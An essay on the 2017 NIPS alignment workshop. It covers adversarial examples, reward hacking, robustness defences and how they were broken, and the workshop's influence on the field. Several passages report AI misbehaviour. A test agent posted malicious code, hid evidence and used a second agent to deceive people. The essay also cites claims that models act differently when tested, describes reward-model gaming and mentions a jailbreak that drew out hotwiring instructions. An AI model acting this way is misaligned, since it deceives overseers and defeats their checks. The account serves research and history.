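He considered two ways around the problem. The first was for an agent to imitate things people have liked before instead of searching for the best possible option. This is easier but still hard to get right. For example, one image generator had learned to add floating symbols to pictures of cats, presumably because so many cat pictures online have captions. The second was for an agent to act only when it is confident. But models often assign much higher confidence to adversarial examples than to ordinary images they classify correctly, so an agent that asked for help only when unsure would fail to ask when it most needed help.

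"Exactly the same" is too strong, because an attacker can alter any pixel, while an agent can only reach situations that its actions lead to. The agent also usually learns about the reward model by trial and error instead of by inspecting it. Goodfellow seems to have recognised this, since he wrote under future work that small pixel changes "are not the real problem" and that alignment researchers should study the inputs that reward-maximising agents will visit. The Pong experiment is a small example of such a study, in which the agent did find the gap.

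Goodfellow also doubted that alignment was the best route to safety. People have different values, and some have bad ones. An aligned machine needs an accurate model of human preferences, and he thought building one was less likely to succeed than giving the machine a simple principle, such as having little impact or taking only reversible actions. He was also not convinced that alignment was required, since people live and work together without sharing all their goals. These doubts are fair, but avoiding side effects also depends on knowing which changes people mind, as the talks on vases and carpets showed.

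### The two defences

Goodfellow then presented two recent defences that he had helped develop. Thermometer encoding was meant to make networks less linear. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves this row unchanged. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy et al., 2018) tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It reported that combining the encoding with adversarial training raised accuracy from 50% to 79% under the strongest known attack, which was white-box, meaning that the attacker knew everything about the network.

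*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) overturned this result in February 2018, two months after the workshop. It showed that the encoding had mainly made the network harder to attack with existing tools. Attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how each small change to the input affects the error. Thermometer encoding works in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues ran the network as normal but replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when calculating which way to change the pixels.

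Against this attack, the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding alone fell from 50% to 0%. With adversarial training as well, it fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had lowered accuracy under attack. In the original tests, adversarial examples made for a different network had done more damage than the white-box attack. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full knowledge of a network should never do worse than one without it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same conference and found that seven relied on the same effect as thermometer encoding. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

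Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) presented the other defence, ensemble adversarial training, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They had found a flaw in the faster form of adversarial training that researchers used on large image collections, which generates each adversarial example with a single calculation on the network being trained. The network could do well in training without becoming robust, by distorting its own gradient so that the calculation produced weak examples. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking. One network trained this way misclassified 27% of images under the attack used in training, but 65% when the attacker first made a small random change to each image.

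They took some of the practice examples from other networks, which the network in training could not influence. They then tested networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a range of attacks developed on other networks. Under the most damaging attack, the error rate was 44% for an undefended network, 35% with ordinary adversarial training and 27% with the ensemble method, compared with 20% on unaltered images. The model also finished first of 70 entries in the opening round of a NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial defences. Goodfellow told the workshop that all top ten entries in a later round used the method.

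Athalye and colleagues did not try to break ensemble adversarial training, because its developers, Tramèr and colleagues, had claimed only that it resisted black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues reported that white-box attacks still worked. They also acknowledged that an attacker who can query a network repeatedly and see its confidence each time can estimate the gradient and fool it. This limitation is probably more relevant to alignment, because an agent in training gets a numerical score from the reward model for everything it does, which makes it more like this attacker than like one who has to prepare an attack elsewhere.

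### Classifiers that can decline to answer

William Wang's contributed talk, *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, addressed false confidence in classifiers. In the paper of the same name, Wang and colleagues trained a standard network to recognise handwritten digits, then tested it on a mixture of digits and 31,460 characters from other alphabets, after removing those that looked like digits. Ideally, the network would be less confident about the unfamiliar characters and could decline to classify them. But of the 5,644 images it classified with the highest possible confidence, 343 were not digits. No confidence threshold could get the error rate below 6%.

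Wang and colleagues proposed training a separate image generator for each digit. To classify a picture, the system searches each generator for the closest match it can produce, then chooses the digit whose generator came closest. If none comes close, the system can decline to answer. The best version was right on 98.35% of ordinary digits, slightly less often than the standard network. On the mixed test, however, a strict enough threshold removed every error. A combined system, which used the generators to decide whether to answer and the standard network to choose the answer, did at least as well as the standard network alone at every threshold.

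Small black-and-white digits are an easy case, and Wang and colleagues knew of no generator at the time that could do the same for complex photographs. The unfamiliar characters were also not adversarial, meaning designed to fool the system. The paper hints at what might happen if they were. Wang and colleagues considered replacing their simple measure of distance with a neural network that judges similarity, but warned that the search could then find images that the network scores as similar but that don't look similar. That would be another case of Goodfellow's problem, in a system meant to help with it.

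### Whether a learned reward has to be robust

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research non-profit FAR AI, made a broader version of Goodfellow's argument five years later. It pointed out that most alignment proposals use one AI system to train or check another, and that they fail if the system being trained can exploit the one judging it. It rated this risk as high for learning from human feedback, where exploiting the judge directly increases the reward.

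FAR AI also had evidence against the hope that more capable systems would become robust on their own. Its researchers had trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of their games. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because programs learn it by playing against opponents who are trying to beat them. FAR AI put the chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society at only 20%, and preferred to look for alignment methods that could tolerate exploitable models.

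The main reply is that learning from human feedback may already be such a method. A reward model only has to be right about what the agent is doing now, not about every possible behaviour. If the agent exploits an error in the model, the resulting behaviour appears in the next batch of comparisons, people mark it down, and the model improves. Developers can also penalise the agent for moving too far from its starting behaviour. On this view, poor robustness increases the amount of feedback people have to provide but does not make training fail.

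The Pong experiment supports the reply, because the endless rallies appeared when the feedback stopped at the start of training. The disagreement is partly about how much feedback is needed. A modest amount will be enough if each correction also fixes many similar errors, but if people have to correct errors one at a time, the agent may find new ones faster than they can respond. FAR AI accepted that continuing feedback helps but saw a significant risk that it would not keep up. It also raised the possibility that the agent might learn to fool the people giving the feedback, in which case more feedback would make the problem worse.

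Recent evidence makes this last possibility harder to dismiss. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that he meant AI systems would be in charge and individuals would be powerless to stop them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarised part of the concern as models trained to get high scores learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When people got in its way, it hid the evidence and set up a second agent that posed as a user to persuade them the code was acceptable.

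The incident shows that a current system can manipulate the human judgement that the reply relies on. It does not show that the agent had exploited a reward model, because the people it deceived were not grading its training. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. People cannot mark down behaviour that an agent shows only when it thinks nobody is checking.

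Even so, in his interview with Patel the same month, Christiano expected that improving the method by fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

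## Evidence of the workshop's influence

The workshop may have helped to make alignment a normal subject for machine learning researchers. It deserves little of the credit for learning from human feedback becoming a standard way to train language models, because Christiano's paper was also in the main conference that week, where many more people could come across it.

### Accounts by people at the conference

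The most direct account is Viktoriya Krakovna's post "AI safety going mainstream at NIPS 2017", on her blog, Deep Safety. The *January 2018 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, quoted her impression that near-term AI safety had already become mainstream and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". Near-term safety covers problems that current systems already have, such as bias, and long-term safety includes value alignment. She thought there was a lot of great long-term content that year, and mentioned the Aligned AI workshop and several talks in the main conference.

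Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute and works on AI safety at DeepMind, so she had reasons to welcome the trend. But she had also written about the two previous conferences and could compare them with this one, and "slowly" is a cautious word.

David Abel, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University, had a similar impression. Two days after the workshop, he wrote that AI safety research was "starting to mix with the broader machine learning community" (Abel, 2017, *NeurIPS 2017*). He added that the two groups had cared about some of the same problems for a while, but with different motives, methods and vocabulary. He probably did not get this impression from the workshop, since he spent that Saturday at another one, on hierarchical reinforcement learning (Abel, 2017, *NIPS 2017 Notes*). His conference diary also has entries on two alignment papers from the main conference,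 which are a likelier source.

The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Evans and Leike had both presented work at the workshop, which is useful confirmation because the programme shows only what the organisers planned. The institute also hosted an AI safety lunch at the conference, which it described as well attended, but it did not mention the size of the workshop's audience, and no headcount has been found. NIPS had asked for workshops with medium-sized audiences, so even a full room would have held a small fraction of the conference's attendees.

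Other summaries of the week did not mention the workshop. Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017) covered sponsors, submissions and popular videos, but did not mention AI safety. Abel's five highlights were talks on energy, bias, reproducibility and experimental rigour, and a different workshop, which he had attended. These omissions suggest that alignment was not what most people were talking about that week, but they are only weak evidence against the workshop's importance. Synced did not discuss any individual workshop, and the conference streamed some other sessions on Facebook but not the workshops, so people who were not in the room had little information about them.

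### Alignment in the rest of the programme

More than 8,000 people registered for NIPS 2017. The alignment workshop was one of more than 40 workshops held over two days (NIPS, 2017).

Several of the people involved also helped organise other workshops at NIPS 2017. Steinhardt co-organised one on computer security on the Friday, and Goodfellow co-organised one on machine deception. Dragan co-organised one on transport systems that ran at the same time as the alignment workshop. These people were already well established at NIPS and did not need an alignment workshop to be heard. Their ideas were also spreading in other ways. The organisers of a workshop on art and music, held the day before, cited Christiano's paper as an example of work from "the AI Safety community" on keeping people in control of learning systems.

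The main programme is stronger evidence that alignment had become respectable, because its papers had to pass competitive review. Reviewers accepted 679 of 3,240 submissions, and only 40 became oral presentations. One was *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by two of the workshop's organisers, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, with Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell.

Their main example is a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to keep to dirt paths where it can. She writes a reward function with dirt and grass in mind but doesn't consider that the robot might come across lava, so the function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through the lava if that is the shorter way.

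Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she designed it for. They assumed that she is more likely to choose a reward function if it produces good behaviour in those situations. If *s* is the stated reward and *r* is the true one, then

P(*s* | *r*) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*(*s*, *r*)).

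Here *V*(*s*, *r*) is how much true reward the robot would earn in the training situations by pursuing *s*, and a higher *β* means a more reliable designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward Alice wrote.

A robot might start out thinking there is a 99% chance that lava is harmless and a 1% chance that it is disastrous. There was no lava in training, so any reward function Alice could have written would have done equally well there whether lava was harmless or disastrous. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her choice, and the probabilities stay at 99% and 1%. But it can be fairly sure that Alice doesn't secretly prefer grass to dirt, because if she did, her stated reward would have produced bad behaviour in training.

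Suppose a shortcut through the lava is worth 9 if lava is harmless and −91 if it is disastrous, while the way round is worth 7. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the shortcut is worth 8 on average, so a robot that maximised the average would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot averse to risk, and a robot that plans for the worst plausible reward goes round. In their experiments, this approach helped to reduce side effects and reward hacking. However, such a robot may also avoid harmless things that were missing from its training, such as a wooden bridge, and the approach depends on the robot noticing that lava is new.

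In a review that NIPS published, one reviewer thought the paper offered "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem". The reviewer evidently regarded value alignment as an existing research problem that a NIPS paper could contribute to. The main conference also included the papers on human preferences and on interrupting groups of agents. Reviewers had accepted all three papers before the workshop met, so the workshop cannot be the reason alignment was in the main programme that year.

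The Future of Life Institute held its Ethics of Value Alignment workshop in Long Beach outside the NIPS program. It opened with a dinner on Saturday evening, after the NIPS workshop had finished, and the discussions were on Sunday. Perry (2017), in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, complained that the conversation about alignment had so far been mainly among technical researchers and had neglected social, political and philosophical questions. The speakers included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Thomas Metzinger and the writer Sam Harris. Hadfield-Menell gave a short talk on the ethics of machines manipulating people, and Krakovna spoke about how technical problems limit the ethical options. The meeting shows that interest in alignment extended beyond computer science, but it is not evidence about mainstream machine learning.

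### What was new in 2017

Long-term safety had been on the NIPS programme since at least 2015. In *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, Krakovna (2015) described a symposium she had helped to organise on the social effects of machine learning. Shane Legg of DeepMind recommended research on interrupting AI systems, containing them and keeping their goals stable. Andrew Ng of Baidu compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, although he agreed that somebody should work on long-term safety.

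In 2016 the main conference accepted a paper on value alignment by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan. They studied how a person can teach a robot their goals through demonstrations designed to be instructive, for example by showing it how to make coffee instead of letting it watch them make their own. The conference also accepted a paper that year on exploring an unknown environment without getting into irreversible situations. The Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop also covered long-term problems.

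The 2017 workshop was probably the first at NIPS to make value alignment its title and whole subject, though alignment had been discussed at NIPS before and earlier workshops had included papers on it. Krakovna had noted in 2016 that most of that year's long-term safety papers were about inverse reinforcement learning, and hoped for a wider range at the next conference. The 2017 workshop was more varied, with talks on side effects, interruptions, adversarial examples and contract law. It is evidence that five organisers thought there was enough good work to fill a day and that NIPS was willing to host them, but it doesn't show whether the workshop persuaded anyone new.

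### Later workshops

The clearest successor was a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference. Around 100 people attended, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019). Hadfield-Menell and Goodfellow gave invited talks, and Krueger presented a paper on systems that have an incentive to change the data they encounter. His example was a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee and wakes the owner early to make the prediction easier. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote another of the workshop's papers, on regulating AI.

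Some of the ideas also carried over. The panels discussed the view, which Goodfellow had argued in 2017, that an agent exploiting its reward function is finding adversarial examples for it. He also urged researchers to look beyond small changes to images, which he had listed as future work in his earlier slides.

ICLR's 2019 workshop, *Safe Machine Learning*, is weak evidence that alignment had become dominant. Of its 35 accepted papers, Krakovna counted five on long-term safety or value alignment and 14 on adversarial examples. The official description divided the subject into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). The first two resemble the 2017 workshop's challenges of learning rewards and engineering reliable systems, but the organisers took the scheme from a 2018 work by Ortega and colleagues. They also hoped to make the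 ICLR community "more aware" that the impact of its work mattered, which suggests they thought some researchers still needed persuading. The workshop's timing shows little either, because ICLR had not held workshops on particular topics before 2019.

By 2023 an alignment workshop could attract a larger crowd. FAR AI hosted the New Orleans Alignment Workshop on 10 and 11 December, just before NeurIPS. In *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, Tan (2024) reported 149 participants, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as universities and governments, and more than 500 guests at a social event. Two of the 2017 speakers also spoke at the workshop. Evans discussed whether language models might learn to cheat on evaluations, and Hadfield proposed a national registry of AI systems. Goodfellow had warned that alignment is not much use in a model that is easy to fool, and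 Zico Kolter demonstrated this by getting GPT-3.5, a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, to explain how to hotwire a car.

Tan credited the New Orleans event with having "brought AI alignment into the mainstream". Six years earlier, Krakovna had seen long-term safety slowly entering the mainstream. Both may be partly right, since a subject can reach different parts of the mainstream at different times. But Tan was writing for the organisation that hosted the event, and may have been inclined to see it as important.

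Adam Gleave, who also spoke in New Orleans, gave a different explanation. In FAR AI's *AGI Safety*, he said the change began in 2016, when theoretical problems started to become more concrete. Leading AI developers set up safety or alignment teams, and academic researchers paid more attention. More recently, some of the world's most powerful companies had made building artificial general intelligence their mission. These developments could explain most of the growth in alignment research without the workshop.

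The conference also grew. *My trip to NeurIPS 2025*, an attendee's report, gives its size as 29,000, more than three and a half times the 2017 figure. The attendee went partly to meet other AI safety researchers and to present a poster at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The 2017 organisers had listed human inspection of models as one way to make systems reliable, but no talk title mentioned it. Safety researchers evidently had a place at the conference by 2025, but a conference that grows this much will attract more of them even if their share of the field stays the same.

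### Later careers

If the workshop helped make alignment respectable, some of the people involved should have been able to build ordinary academic careers on alignment research. Hadfield-Menell was about to become an assistant professor at MIT, focusing on value alignment, when AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, interviewed him in June 2021. But he already had papers on the subject in the main conference in 2016 and 2017, and a hiring committee would normally give those far more weight than organising a workshop.

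Krueger may also have helped persuade Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, to take AI risk seriously. In an online comment, Krakovna gave "David" much of the credit for this, after many conversations about alignment during David's PhD. She probably meant Krueger, who was at MILA, the institute Bengio founded. Bengio gave the keynote in New Orleans in 2023. If Krakovna is right, those conversations, held in Montréal over several years, may have been the most consequential persuading that any of the organisers did.
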